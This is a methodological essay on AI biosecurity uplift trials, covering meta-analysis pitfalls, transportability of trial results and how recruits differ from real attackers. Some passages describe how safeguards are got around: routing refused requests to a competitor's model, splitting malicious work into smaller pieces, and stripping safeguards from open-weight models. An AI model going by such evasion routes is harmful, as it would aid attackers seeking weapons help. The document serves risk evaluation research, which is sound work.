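A short label can hide differences in safeguards. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. Trials of the two could give very different results. But ordinary safeguards may not stop people. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, about 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them.

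Time limits could change the result in either direction. A chatbot can summarize in minutes what might take days to find by searching, so a short trial favors the group with AI. Over eight weeks, people without AI have time to catch up, but those with it also have time to learn how to use the models well.

Scoring matters just as much. Amazon's standard would require a gain of about one point on OpenAI's ten-point scale, so the experts' gain of 0.88 would fall just short even if it had been statistically significant. The 12-point rise in accuracy that Scale AI and SecureBio measured would be large enough. Neither comparison shows that one AI system was more dangerous than another, because a point on a grader's scale isn't equivalent to a correct answer on a multiple-choice test.

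### Why an average would mean little

The eight disagreeing results are hard to combine in a meta-analysis, which medical researchers use to get a more precise estimate from trials of similar treatments. The first obstacle is that the results are a mix of ratios of scores, differences in success rates, counts of errors, and verdicts on whether a plan passed a threshold. Statisticians can convert some of these to a common scale, but the underlying tasks would still differ.

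Suppose AI raises accuracy on a quiz fourfold (a risk ratio of 4) and has no effect on a laboratory task (a risk ratio of 1). The average ratio is 2.5, which describes neither task. Now suppose three more teams run the same quiz, perhaps because quizzes are cheap, and get the same result. The average rises to 3.4, even though AI has not become more useful and no one has learned anything new about laboratory work.

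Standard methods for combining trials could make this worse, because they give more weight to more precise results. Judging by the confidence intervals, the Scale AI and SecureBio result would count about six times as much as the primary result of Hong and colleagues. That weighting makes sense when two trials estimate the same quantity. Here it would favor a trial of answering questions at a computer over a trial of eight weeks of laboratory work because of its precision, which is unrelated to how well either trial represents an attack.

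An average across trials would be easier to interpret if researchers had drawn the tasks, recruits and models at random from all those relevant to a threat, but no one has done this. An average would also be meaningful if many laboratories ran the same protocol, because the task and the AI access would not vary.

### Does AI help with knowledge but not with laboratory work?

People often summarize these trials by saying that AI helps novices with knowledge but not with laboratory work. The two largest studies devoted to novices in biology seem to support this. Scale AI and SecureBio found a large effect on computer-based questions, while Hong and colleagues found no significant effect on their primary laboratory outcome. Better models are unlikely to explain the contrast, since both studies used models from mid-2025, and safeguards are also unlikely to explain it, since the laboratory participants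 had the less restricted models.

However, the trials of written work don't agree with one another. RAND and OpenAI found no significant uplift, and in Amazon's trial the biological plans did not show material uplift. Scale AI and SecureBio found none on their longest task, even though participants did all of it at a computer. If "knowledge" explained the results, these trials should have found uplift too.

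The evidence about laboratory work is also weaker than the summary suggests. Hong and colleagues could not rule out that AI doubled the completion rate, and the results of the small pilot at Los Alamos tended to favor AI. These results are not good evidence that AI helps, but they also don't support the claim that it doesn't.

The contrast also depends on the choice of measure. The risk ratio for cell culture in the Cambridge trial, 1.25, is much smaller than the ratio of about 3.4 for computer-based questions. But the differences in percentage points are similar, roughly 13 for cell culture and 12 for the questions. The cell culture ratio is low partly because 55% of people succeeded without AI, so the success rate could not double.

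The two studies differ in other ways that could produce the same pattern:

- A participant can submit an AI model's answer to a written question almost unchanged. About 80% of those with AI in the Scale AI and SecureBio study asked a model for direct answers to key questions. The study therefore measured partly what the models knew and partly what people could do with them.
- The control group had 90 minutes for a typical question, against eight weeks in the laboratory to learn from videos and repeated attempts.
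- The computer-based study scored each answer separately. The main laboratory outcome required success at three tasks, so someone whom AI had helped with two of them still counted as a failure.
- Most participants who answered written questions had no scientific training, whereas half of the laboratory recruits were in biological fields and may have had less to gain from basic explanations.

The Cambridge trial itself provides better evidence of a gap between knowing and doing, since many people with AI asked for the right materials and then misused them. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found wrong advice in the same records, which is a failure of knowledge. The common summary may be right, because text conveys equipment handling poorly, but the comparison between trials doesn't yet establish it. A direct test would give the same recruits a written and a hands-on version of one task and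 randomly assign AI access for each.

### Missing and thinly reported trials

All of these comparisons depend on which results organizations choose to publish. In a July 2025 table, the Future of Life Institute listed one uplift trial by Anthropic and none by DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. The table apparently covers only recent models, since OpenAI had published its trial in 2024. Outsiders also can't tell whether a company with no entry ran no trial or ran one and didn't publish the result.

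Some published results contain too little detail to use. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that in chemistry the model gave "significant uplift" over a non-expert control group with the internet alone, but it provides no scores. Readers can't calculate the size of the effect or tell whether "significant" means statistically significant. The same card describes five three-person teams who planned a biological attack scenario and reported moderate to high uplift, which is their own opinion of how much the model helped.

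Anthropic's more recent reports rely even more on such opinions. The September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 describes ratings by experts and non-experts but reports no control group for them. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, points out that most of the company's judgment about novel weapons depends on this kind of red-teaming. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a finding about Mythos 5.2, released in November, that 13 of 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of 16 in another thought they could not have done the task in 16 hours without the model. The quoted passages don't mention a group that attempted the tasks without it.

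Such statements are weak evidence of uplift because people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. In the Cambridge trial, the control group became more convinced over time that AI would have helped them, but they completed the core sequence about as often as the group with AI.

Anthropic is running fewer controlled trials. It says it may omit them for models that don't push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. It already treats its leading models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and applies safeguards accordingly, so controlled trials with novices would add little to its decision. They would still give researchers useful data on how uplift varies.

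Selective publication could distort the record in either direction. Suppose researchers run trials with ten people per group and publish only those that find statistically significant uplift. If two people in the control group succeed, at least eight in the AI group must succeed for the difference to be significant by Fisher's exact test. The published risk ratio in such a trial would be at least 4, even if the true ratio were 1.5, because only trials in which chance exaggerated the effect would reach significance.

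A developer might instead hold back a large effect, either because it would alarm customers and regulators or because the details could help an attacker. Published results would then understate uplift. The existing record doesn't clearly fit either pattern. RAND, OpenAI and Active Site all published results without significant uplift on their main measures. Anthropic published evidence of uplift in 2025 and introduced stricter protections with the same model, saying it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. These cases show that organizations sometimes publish unwelcome or unexciting results, but not how often they withhold them. Medical researchers can estimate that by comparing published trials with a public register of trials that began, but uplift trials have no complete register that would allow the same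 comparison.

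## Under what conditions can a result be carried to other people?

If a trial's average effect depends on its mix of recruits, an obvious remedy is to recalculate it for a different mix. The conditions under which this gives the right answer are called transportability. Most of the difficulty is in justifying the recalculation, because the arithmetic is easy.

In a hypothetical trial, researchers randomly assign 500 people to AI access and 500 to the internet alone. Each group contains 400 people without laboratory experience and 100 with some.

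| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 20 of 400 (5%) | 24 of 400 (6%) | 1 point |
| Some experience | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 20 points |
| Everyone | 40 of 500 (8%) | 64 of 500 (12.8%) | 4.8 points |

Suppose a target population has the opposite mix, with 20% of people inexperienced and 80% having some experience. If people at each experience level gain as much as they did in the trial, the average gain is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 20 = 16.2 percentage points, more than three times the trial's result.

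The general rule, called the transport formula, is:

*gain in the target = sum, over all kinds of people, of (share of that kind in the target) × (gain for that kind in the trial)*

Demographers have used this sort of averaging for about a century. It weights the success rates from the trial by the mix of people in the target population. It needs no other data from the target, which is useful when nobody can run an experiment there.

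Even a rough idea of the mix is useful. If *q* is the share of experienced people, the gain in this example is 1 + 19*q* points. If we know only that *q* is between one-third and two-thirds, we can still conclude that the gain is between about 7 and 14 points.

### The five conditions

The epidemiologist Issa Dahabreh and his collaborators have worked out what must be true for the formula to hold. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, list five conditions. For an uplift trial they amount to the following:

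- Consistency: the result we observe for a person with AI access is the result that this person would get whenever they had AI access, and likewise without it.
- Exchangeability within the trial: among participants with the same recorded characteristics, the two groups would have done equally well on average if both had used AI, or if neither had.
- Positivity of assignment: every kind of participant had some chance of ending up in either group.
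- Exchangeability between trial and target: people with the same recorded characteristics would succeed at the same average rate in the trial and in the target, both with AI and without it.
- Positivity of participation: every relevant kind of person in the target had some chance of taking part in the trial.

Random assignment satisfies exchangeability within the trial and positivity of assignment. Consistency requires a well-defined treatment, meaning one with a single version or with versions whose differences don't affect the outcome (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2017, *Extending inferences from randomized participants to all eligible individuals*). The changing mixture of models in the Cambridge trial may not meet this requirement. People in a target population who used a later model, or one with safety filters, would receive a different version of the treatment.

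Consistency also requires that taking part in the trial has no effect of its own. If participants work harder because researchers are watching them, their results don't show what they would do unobserved.

Randomization doesn't ensure that the two conditions linking the trial to the target hold. Researchers can partly check positivity of participation by comparing the kinds of people in the trial and the target. They can't test exchangeability between trial and target, because they have no results from the target. Suppose the experienced people in the invented trial were recent graduates, while those in the target had spent years in professional laboratories and gained only 10 points from AI. The target's true gain would be 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 points. The formula would still give 16.2, and researchers couldn't detect the error from the trial's data.

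Recording more characteristics makes the condition more believable, since people who match on ten characteristics are more alike than people who match on one. But it also leaves fewer participants with each combination of characteristics. Five yes-or-no characteristics have 32 possible combinations, so a trial with 153 participants, like the one in Cambridge, would average about five people per combination, or two or three in each group.

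Researchers can ignore a difference between the trial's participants and other people if it doesn't affect the outcome once they have accounted for other characteristics. Dahabreh and colleagues' tutorial gives the example of location, in a trial that recruited only in certain places. If location meets this condition, a result from Boston could apply to similar people in Toronto, provided that the two laboratories were also alike in everything that affects success.

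### Weighting and prediction

The formula is simple enough to apply by hand when there are only two kinds of people. But real participants differ in age, education, computer skills and much else, so researchers use statistical models, in one of two ways.

The first is weighting, which counts some participants more heavily than others until the trial resembles the target. Experienced people make up 80% of the target but 20% of the invented trial, so each of them counts as four people, and each inexperienced person counts as a quarter. In the AI group, the weighted number of successes is 24 × 0.25 + 40 × 4 = 166 out of 500, or 33.2%. In the control group, it is 20 × 0.25 + 20 × 4 = 85 out of 500, or 17%. The difference is again 16.2 points. When there are many characteristics, researchers use a model to estimate how likely each kind of person was to take part, and the least likely get the largest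 weights.

The alternative is to model the outcome. Researchers use the trial to predict success from people's characteristics, separately for participants with and without AI. They then apply both predictions to each person in a sample from the target population and average the differences between the two.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. The trial's own gain of 4.8 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 9. The reweighted gain of 16.2 points has an interval of about 6 to 26, more than two and a half times as wide, because the reweighted estimate depends mostly on the 200 experienced participants.

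Dahabreh and colleagues tested each method in simulations, where the true effect was known. In one set, the trial had 200 participants from a cohort of 2,000, and people who stood to benefit more were more likely to join. The trial's unadjusted result was too high by 0.77 on average, when the true effect in the target population was about 0.9. Weighting and outcome modeling both removed nearly all of this error, but even the more stable version of weighting produced estimates with about 15 times the variance of the outcome model's.

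Every model in these simulations had the right form, which helped both methods. In practice no one knows the right form, so Dahabreh and colleagues favor "doubly robust" methods, which combine the two models and give a valid answer if either one is correct. These methods do not correct for a relevant characteristic that nobody recorded.

Dahabreh and colleagues applied the calculation to data from a heart surgery study. Of 2,099 eligible patients, 780 agreed to be randomly assigned to surgery with medication or medication alone, and 1,319 declined. Among participants with complete records, the ten-year death rate was 3.0 percentage points lower with surgery (95% interval from an 8.7-point reduction to a 2.7-point increase). For those who had declined, the estimated reduction was 1.3 to 1.9 points, depending on the method. These estimates differed little from the trial result because the two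 groups had similar recorded characteristics.

That study had records of the people in its target population, which uplift researchers lack. No one has a representative sample of would-be attackers, so researchers have to assume their mix of characteristics.

### Which differences matter?

A target population always differs from a trial's participants in many ways, and most warnings about external validity only list the differences. The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private." They propose making the assumptions explicit in a diagram.

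Their selection diagrams start from an ordinary causal diagram, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first may affect the second. They then add a marker, *S*, with an arrow to anything whose causes may differ between the two populations. For the invented trial, the diagram is:

*AI access → success ← laboratory experience ← S*

The arrow from *S* means that the populations may differ in experience. There is no arrow directly from *S* to success because we assume that people with the same experience and the same AI access succeed equally often in both places. Under that assumption, every path from *S* to success runs through experience, so reweighting by experience is enough.

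If the target also had worse equipment, the diagram would have a second arrow, from *S* directly to success. Reweighting by experience would not correct for this, because people with equal experience would still get different results in the trial and in the target.

An arrow from *S* to AI access would mean that people in one population are more inclined to use chatbots of their own accord. This difference doesn't bias the estimated effect of access, because the trial assigned access at random, regardless of who wanted a chatbot. It changes only how many people in the target population would experience that effect.

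Whether a result applies to another population can depend on why the two populations differ on a measured trait. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply in New York. The effect depends on age, but researchers recorded only language skill, which rises with age and has no effect of its own. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged if New Yorkers have better language skills only because they acquire them younger, since the two cities then have the same age mix, but not if they have better skills because they are older. Researchers can't tell which explanation is right from data on language skill alone.

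When uplift researchers measure experience with a questionnaire, as Hong and colleagues did, a higher average score in another country might reflect more time in laboratories, or it might mean that schools there teach the vocabulary earlier. In the second case, the trial's result needs no adjustment, and reweighting by score would introduce an error.

The simple formula also works only if AI access doesn't change the characteristics being adjusted for. The number of attempts people make at a task doesn't meet this condition, because a chatbot may lead them to try more often or give up sooner. To adjust for attempts, researchers would need to know how many attempts people in the target population would make with AI, which they can't learn by observing those people without it.

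Pearl and Bareinboim's rules assume the worst case, in which anything that affects success may also change how much AI helps. But some characteristics may affect success without changing the absolute gain from AI. If patience adds 3 percentage points to a person's chance of success with or without AI, a more patient population will have higher success rates but the same percentage-point gain. The risk ratio would still change, so patience is an effect modifier on the ratio scale but not on the difference scale.

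### A constant ratio or a constant difference?

Suppose that AI raises novices' success from 5% to 7%, and someone wants to predict its effect on people who succeed 40% of the time without it. The novices' result corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.4 and a difference of 2 points. If the ratio is the same for the second group, their success rises to 56%. If the difference is the same, it rises to 42%. Two other common measures give further answers:

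| What stays constant | Value for novices | Predicted success with AI, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of failure rates | 0.979 | 41.3% |
| Risk difference | 2 points | 42% |
| Odds ratio | 1.43 | 48.8% |
| Risk ratio | 1.4 | 56% |

All four predictions agree perfectly with the novices' data. The choice among them changes the estimated gain from about 1 point to 16.

Assuming that both the ratio and the difference carry over doesn't avoid the choice, because the two assumptions are largely incompatible, as Dahabreh, Robertson and Steingrimsson (2022) show in *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions*. Let *a* be the success rate without AI in the trial, *b* the rate without AI in the target population, and *r* a risk ratio that both share. The risk differences are then (*r* − 1)*a* and (*r* − 1)*b*. These are equal only if AI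 has no effect (*r* = 1) or the two populations have the same success rate without AI (*a* = *b*). The same is true within each group when people are sorted by experience.

Many medical researchers believe that ratios are more stable than differences. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) gives a supporting example from earlier trials of treatment for high blood pressure. Treatment multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 in both low-risk and higher-risk patients, but it reduced the risk by 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 8 points in the second.

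*Causal inference under transportability assumptions for conditional relative effect measures* (Wang, Levis and colleagues, 2024) describes circumstances that could favor a constant ratio. Trial participants may do better than other patients on any treatment, for example because they follow instructions more closely or receive extra medical advice. If that multiplies the success rate by the same factor in both groups, the difference between the two rates changes but their ratio stays the same. Good equipment and helpful staff could have the same effect in an uplift trial.

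Yet Dahabreh and colleagues see no logical reason why ratios should be more stable in general, and they recommend judging each case separately. For uplift, the best guide is probably how AI helps. For example, a task might have a planning step followed by a hands-on step, with AI raising everyone's chance of getting through the planning from 50% to 70%. If novices who get that far complete the hands-on step 10% of the time and experienced people 80% of the time, AI raises overall success from 5% to 7% for novices and from 40% to 56% for experienced people. The ratio is 1.4 in both groups because AI helps everyone equally with the planning and the groups differ only in the hands-on step.

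AI might instead offer a separate way to succeed, which works for about 2% of the people who would otherwise fail. The success rate would again rise from 5% to 7% for novices, but only from 40% to 41.3% for experienced people, because fewer of them would have failed without AI. The ratio of the failure rate with AI to the failure rate without it would be the same for both groups. Colnet and colleagues derive this measure from a model inspired by Russian roulette, in which a treatment adds an independent chance of the event. They recommend it for treatments that make the event more likely, as AI does if it helps people succeed.

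Colnet and colleagues show that to carry a risk difference over to other people, researchers need to adjust only for characteristics that change the effect, not for everything that predicts success. This advantage is limited when the outcome is a yes or a no. People whose chance of success is already near 100% have little room to gain, so characteristics that predict success can also change the effect.

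To apply a risk ratio to a target population, researchers also need that population's success rate without AI. Dahabreh and colleagues point out that this rate is simple to observe when nobody in the target population has the new treatment yet. If some people already use AI, researchers must estimate the rate from those who don't, and assume that users would do equally well without AI as non-users with the same recorded characteristics.

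Ratios are also easy to average wrongly. In the invented trial, the risk ratio is 1.2 for inexperienced people and 2 for experienced people. Weighting these by each group's share of people gives 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.36, but the trial's actual ratio is 12.8/8 = 1.6. The correct weight is each group's share of the successes without AI, which is one half for both groups.

No general set of weights works for odds ratios. Colnet and colleagues give an example in which a drug's odds ratio is about 0.17 among both women and men, but 0.26 for everyone together. A repeat of the Scale AI and SecureBio study with a different mix of people could therefore produce a different odds ratio from the original 4.16, even if AI helped each kind of person exactly as much as before.

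### People who were never in the trial

Suppose the target also includes experts, but the trial had none. The target is now 20% inexperienced people, 60% people with some experience and 20% experts. The first two groups contribute 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 20 = 12.2 points to the average gain. The experts contribute 0.2 times their own gain, about which the trial provides no information.

Reweighting fails here because the trial included no experts. Their weight would be their share of the target population divided by their share of the trial, or 0.2/0, which is undefined. A computer program might not report the problem, and if it spread the weights over the people in the trial, it would treat experts as though they were like everyone else.

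A statistical model can always extrapolate to people outside the trial, even if the trend doesn't hold for them. The gain from AI rises from 1 percentage point for people with no experience to 20 for people with some, so a straight line through those results gives 39 for experts. But experts might succeed 70% of the time without AI, in which case they can't gain more than 30 points. They might also gain nothing, because they already know what the AI would tell them.

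*Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) describes the same problem in HIV trials that admitted only patients with immune cell counts below, or above, a set level. Even if researchers knew exactly how the effect changed with cell count among those patients, it could follow many different patterns beyond the cutoff.

What remains is to calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values that the evidence allows. Each additional assumption narrows them:

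| What we assume about the experts | Average gain in the target |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −7.8 to 32.2 points |
| They succeed 70% of the time without AI | −1.8 to 18.2 points |
| They succeed 70% of the time without AI, and AI doesn't make them worse | 12.2 to 18.2 points |

The final range may be narrow enough to act on, but it depends partly on beliefs about experts, not only on the trial. The other option, according to *Covariate Selection for Generalizing Experimental Results* (2019), is to restrict the conclusion to people who could have taken part. This is honest but leaves out the experts, who may be the people of most concern.

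Recruiting two or three experts would barely help. If three of the 500 people in each group were experts, each would count as 33 people after weighting, so a single expert's success or failure would move the group's success rate by almost 7 percentage points.

In *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, Lu and Basu (2024) divide a target population into people the trial left out, people it barely included, and people it represented well. They estimate the effect for the well-represented group in the usual way. For the other two groups, they assume the effect is some multiple of that estimate and vary the multiple to see when the conclusion changes.

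The method has been applied to a trial of two treatments for opioid addiction, in which 74% of patients on methadone completed treatment, compared with 46% on buprenorphine. The target population was 166,270 people in treatment across the United States. The trial had excluded 2% of them because they were pregnant or under 18, and had barely represented another 8%. Among the remaining 90%, methadone raised completion by an estimated 24.9 percentage points. Even if the effect in the other 10% were four times as large and in the opposite direction, methadone would still raise completion on average.

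That reassurance comes mostly from the small size of the missing groups. With 10% of the target missing, the effect there would have to be nine times as large in the opposite direction to cancel the benefit. With half of the target missing, an equal and opposite effect would be enough. (The 90% figure was also a choice that Lu and Basu made in advance, since there is no natural line between well and barely represented.)

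The Cambridge trial excluded trained biologists, so a target made up mainly of them would be almost entirely missing from it.

Positivity also fails for every condition that a single site held constant, such as its equipment and rules. Reweighting the site's data can't show what would happen under other conditions, so that evidence has to come from other sites.

### How much could unrecorded differences matter?

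A failure of positivity is easy to detect because anyone can check whether a trial included experts. Exchangeability between the trial participants and the target population can fail undetected, so researchers use sensitivity analysis, in which they assume failures of various sizes and recalculate the result for each.

Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*, describe the size of the failure with two bias functions. The first (*u*₁ here) is the average success rate with AI in the trial minus the rate with AI in the target, among people with the same recorded characteristics. The second (*u*₀ here) is the same difference without AI. The difference *u*₁ − *u*₀, which Dahabreh and colleagues call *δ* (delta), is how much more the trial's participants gain from AI than similar people in the target.

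If *δ* is the same for everyone, the gain in the target is the transported estimate minus *δ*, which is 16.2 − *δ* for the invented trial. For example, if volunteers gain 5 points more than similar people in the target because they are unusually keen on AI, the target's gain would be 11.2 points. A developer that would act on any gain above 10 points would change its decision only if *δ* were at least 6.2. Discussion can then focus on whether a difference that large is believable.

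Researchers cannot calculate *δ* from the trial's data. Dahabreh and colleagues suggest judging its plausible range from how much the effect varies between subgroups, between studies of similar treatments and between populations. In their example, they took two centers with noticeably different results from a ten-center hepatitis C trial and used data from one to predict the treatment's effect on blood platelet counts at the other. They tried values of *δ* from −60 to 60 thousand platelets per milliliter, a range they chose after looking at how widely results differed across the ten centers. The predicted effect changed direction only when *δ* fell below about −25 or −30.

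An uplift trial run at one site doesn't measure how much results vary between sites, so researchers would have to estimate that range from other work, such as experiments repeated at many sites.

Subtracting a fixed number of points also works badly for outcomes that are either success or failure. If 5% of inexperienced people succeed without AI, subtracting 8 points gives a success rate of −3%. *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial* (Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by multiplying the odds of success by an assumed factor, which keeps the rate between 0% and 100%.

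Suppose that people in the target population have half the odds of success with AI that similar trial participants had, perhaps because they are worse at using it, but do equally well without it. Among experienced people, success with AI falls from 40% to 25%, so their gain falls from 20 points to 5. The average gain in the target population falls from 16.2 points to about 3.6. If they are instead less able in general, so that their odds are halved both with and without AI, the average gain is still about 11.2 points. An unrecorded difference in how well people use AI can therefore bias the estimate much more than an equally large difference in general ability.

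## How do trial participants differ from real attackers?

Researchers need some idea of how attackers differ from volunteers to choose a plausible range for *δ*, the extra gain that recruits get compared with similar people in the target population. Some reports skip this step. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which people without a science or engineering background made plans with help from one of two AI models, the new Beam or the existing Kimi K3. The developers mentioned the small sample and an outlier, then wrote that they could "only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors." The small sample and outlier justify a weaker conclusion than this, and the trial included no threat actors.

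Trials usually recruit people who are easy to reach. Paskov and colleagues asked about 16 studies, which mostly recruited through partner organizations, social media or targeted outreach, although seven of them aimed to assess worst-case misuse by an attacker.

A difference that makes attackers more likely to succeed than recruits doesn't necessarily change their uplift, as the earlier example of patience showed.

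### Skill, motivation and time

The word "novice" has no agreed meaning. Hong and colleagues' novices had at most two weeks of hands-on experience, but half were in biological fields. Gupta and colleagues required at least one college course for their biological trial. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a risk analysis of leading AI models, defines novices as people with less than undergraduate-level knowledge of biology and only basic equipment at home. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) compares the safety policies of twelve AI developers. OpenAI's policy counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, and Anthropic's gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of such a background. The Beam recruits had less training than either policy describes.

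Uplift may rise with skill and then fall. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, think people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, for much the same reasons Hong and colleagues gave. Specialists would mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. This is plausible, but no trial has compared enough people at different skill levels to confirm it.

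Motivation is harder to imitate. Recruits work for pay and can quit, while an attacker may continue through months of failure. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests paying participants in a way that mimics an attacker's motivation, though it also says the college students who fill most trials are likely to be highly motivated already. Gupta and colleagues gave each participant a page about an imaginary attacker's life, radicalization and motives. This may help participants write in character for six hours, but it doesn't give them a reason to persist for a year.

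RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words, as a barrier. Its example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case was picked because he succeeded, so it reveals little about how often determined people fail. Because the attack took place in 2011, long before modern chatbots, it suggests that persistence can replace expert help, which would reduce uplift. But persistence could also increase uplift if people who keep asking questions eventually get the AI's advice to work.

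Attackers often have more time than trial participants. Zhang cites 272 terrorism cases in the United States with usable dates. Planning took less than a day in about 5% of cases and 20 days or less in a quarter, but at least a quarter took more than three months. A biological attack would presumably be among those that take longer to plan. Gupta and colleagues told their graders that a real attacker might have weeks or months, and asked them not to mark down brief notes that the writer could evidently have expanded. This instruction allows for unfinished writing, but not for what participants would have learned with more time.

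*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, October 2026) estimates that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to run a whole procedure in weeks to months, but that diagnosing an undocumented problem takes years of experience. These estimates come from SecureBio scientists' laboratory careers, not from an experiment, but the Cambridge results fit them fairly well. Most novices there learned to pipette, and few completed cloning in eight weeks.

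If the estimates are right, more time would raise success both with and without AI. Uplift would shrink if AI mainly speeds up what people would have learned anyway, and grow if it mainly supplies judgment that otherwise takes years to develop.

### Colleagues, money and secrecy

Most trials test people working alone. Zhang cites research that links the size and connectedness of terrorist organizations to how lethal they are. A group needs only one member who is good at using AI. If one person in ten has that skill, a group of five people chosen at random has a 41% chance of including at least one who does, and a real group can recruit for it. A trained colleague might make AI unnecessary, or might catch its mistakes and carry out its advice. Teamwork probably makes success more likely, but its effect on uplift is unknown.

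The budgets of real plots vary widely. According to Zhang's figures, nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000 in today's money, while the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its program to make the nerve agent sarin. Gupta and colleagues gave their imaginary attackers $7,500, or $75,000 for smuggling nuclear material, which is close to the budget of a typical plot but not to those of the best-funded ones. More equipment makes an attack more likely to succeed, but it isn't clear whether it raises or lowers uplift. Spending more on the AI itself is more likely to raise uplift. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute that Zhang cites, models did better at cyber tasks when they had a larger budget for computation.

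Trial participants don't risk arrest, as real attackers do. Fear of detection probably makes attackers less successful overall, because it limits whom they can ask and what they can buy. AI might therefore help them more than it helps trial participants, since a chatbot can replace a teacher or colleague who might become suspicious. But a company that hosts a model can detect and report suspicious conversations, which may discourage attackers from using it fully. Running a model on their own computers would remove that deterrent. Gupta and colleagues had specialists estimate how likely security forces would be to stop each plan, but these estimates don't show how fear would change the planner's behavior.

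### Tools, practice and safeguards

A trial usually fixes which AI models people can use, whereas attackers can combine several. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse that the company disrupted, describes a reseller platform that served life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its Claude models. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Combining models probably increases what people can do with AI, but it reduces what any one model adds, because people who lose access to it can use another. The Beam trial's comparison with Kimi K3 addresses this smaller effect, but comparing two models can't by itself show how much either helps beyond the internet alone.

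Practice with AI probably increases uplift, and trial participants can have more or less of it than real attackers. Zhang's example of a "radicalized graduate researcher" has months to spend and access to a university laboratory, but has used only ordinary consumer chatbots. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, warns that AI company staff may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers. A trial with such staff could overestimate the uplift to Zhang's researcher. It could still underestimate the uplift to the weapons developers in Yemen whom Anthropic describes, who had separate copies of Claude writing code, doing research and checking the code at the same time.

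Safeguards should reduce uplift to attackers, so trials that remove them will overestimate uplift for people who can't get around them. In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but safety classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones gave mostly clerical help. In another, Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian hacking operation, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the user split the work into smaller pieces. A trial without safeguards is more realistic for open-weight models, because users can download these models and remove their safeguards.

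### Novices, groups, insiders and states

These characteristics tend to come in combinations. The table compares five kinds of attacker, based mainly on accounts by Chan and colleagues and by Zhang. Its entries are expectations, since no trial has compared all five.

| Attacker | Main advantage | Main obstacle | What AI might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | No accomplices who could give the plan away | Little training, no laboratory | Information and troubleshooting |
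| Skilled individual | Relevant training, perhaps a laboratory at work | Gaps outside their specialty, no helpers | Planning and knowledge from neighboring fields |
| Organized group | Pooled skills, money and equipment | Coordination, and more people who could be caught | Information that the group can act on |
| Insider | Authorized access to materials and perhaps to restricted AI models | Colleagues who might notice | Help that identity checks would not block |
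| State | Specialists, private data and large facilities | Few technical obstacles | Modest improvements to an already capable program |

Which attackers an AI helps most may also depend on what it can do. The experts cited in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* expected one capability to help mainly groups and highly skilled individuals, and another to help novices as well.

Chan and colleagues think that states and similarly well-resourced groups may gain less from AI in relative terms, but that even a modest gain could matter more in absolute terms. Suppose an attack needs a workable plan followed by laboratory work, and AI raises a lone novice's chance of producing the plan from 10% to 20%. If the novice can carry out a workable plan 10% of the time, AI doubles the overall chance of success, from 1% to 2%. If AI raises a well-equipped group's chance of producing a plan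 from 50% to 60%, and the group can carry one out 80% of the time, its overall chance of success rises from 40% to 48%.

The group's risk ratio is only 1.2, compared with 2 for the novice. But AI raises the group's chance of success by 8 percentage points and the novice's by only 1, because the group can turn most good plans into results. The group might also do more harm when it succeeds. If a successful attack killed 1,000 people on average for the group and 10 for the novice, AI would add 80 expected deaths per attempt by the group and 0.1 per attempt by the novice.

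### Whom should trials study?

Researchers disagree about whether to focus on novices or on people with some expertise. Gupta and colleagues defend studying people with a little training. They point out that most safety policies are concerned with whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat. They believe that skilled people can already plan an attack, and that people with no training could not act on the AI's advice.

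They also argue that including skilled people would inflate the measured effect by mixing existing ability with uplift. This is a weak argument in a randomized trial, because random assignment balances existing ability between the groups.

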